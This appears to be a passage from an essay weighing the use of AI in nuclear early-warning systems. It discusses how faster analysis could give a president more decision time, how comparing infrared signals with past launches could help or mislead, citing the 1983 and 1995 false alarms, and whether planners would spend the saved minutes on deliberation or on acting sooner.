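Supporters of AI in early warning argue that this caution could mean losing a real benefit. Vaddi suggests that faster detection and analysis could give a president more time to decide prudently. Agahi describes systems that compare the infrared signal of a suspected launch with those of earlier missiles. Such a comparison might have revealed that sunlit clouds caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983.

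Software could give a president much more time to decide. Brzezinski expected a president to have only three to seven minutes, presumably after assessment and conferences had used up about 15. If software halved those 15 minutes, the president would have roughly 10 to 14 minutes to decide, at least twice as long. Fewer false alarms would also mean that anyone had to make such a decision less often.

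Comparing a launch with past ones has limits, though. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 may have looked like a Trident missile, so the comparison could have made the false warning more convincing. A new type of missile might match nothing on file, and software that dismissed it for that reason would miss an attack.

Commanders may also use the minutes AI saves to act sooner. The Pentagon wants AI to provide "decision advantage", which usually means deciding faster than the enemy. If the assessment takes seven minutes instead of fifteen, planners could give the president the other eight to decide, or they could move the president's deadline eight minutes earlier in the war plan. They would have to choose before installing the software, because a president in the middle of an alarm will get whatever time the plan allows.
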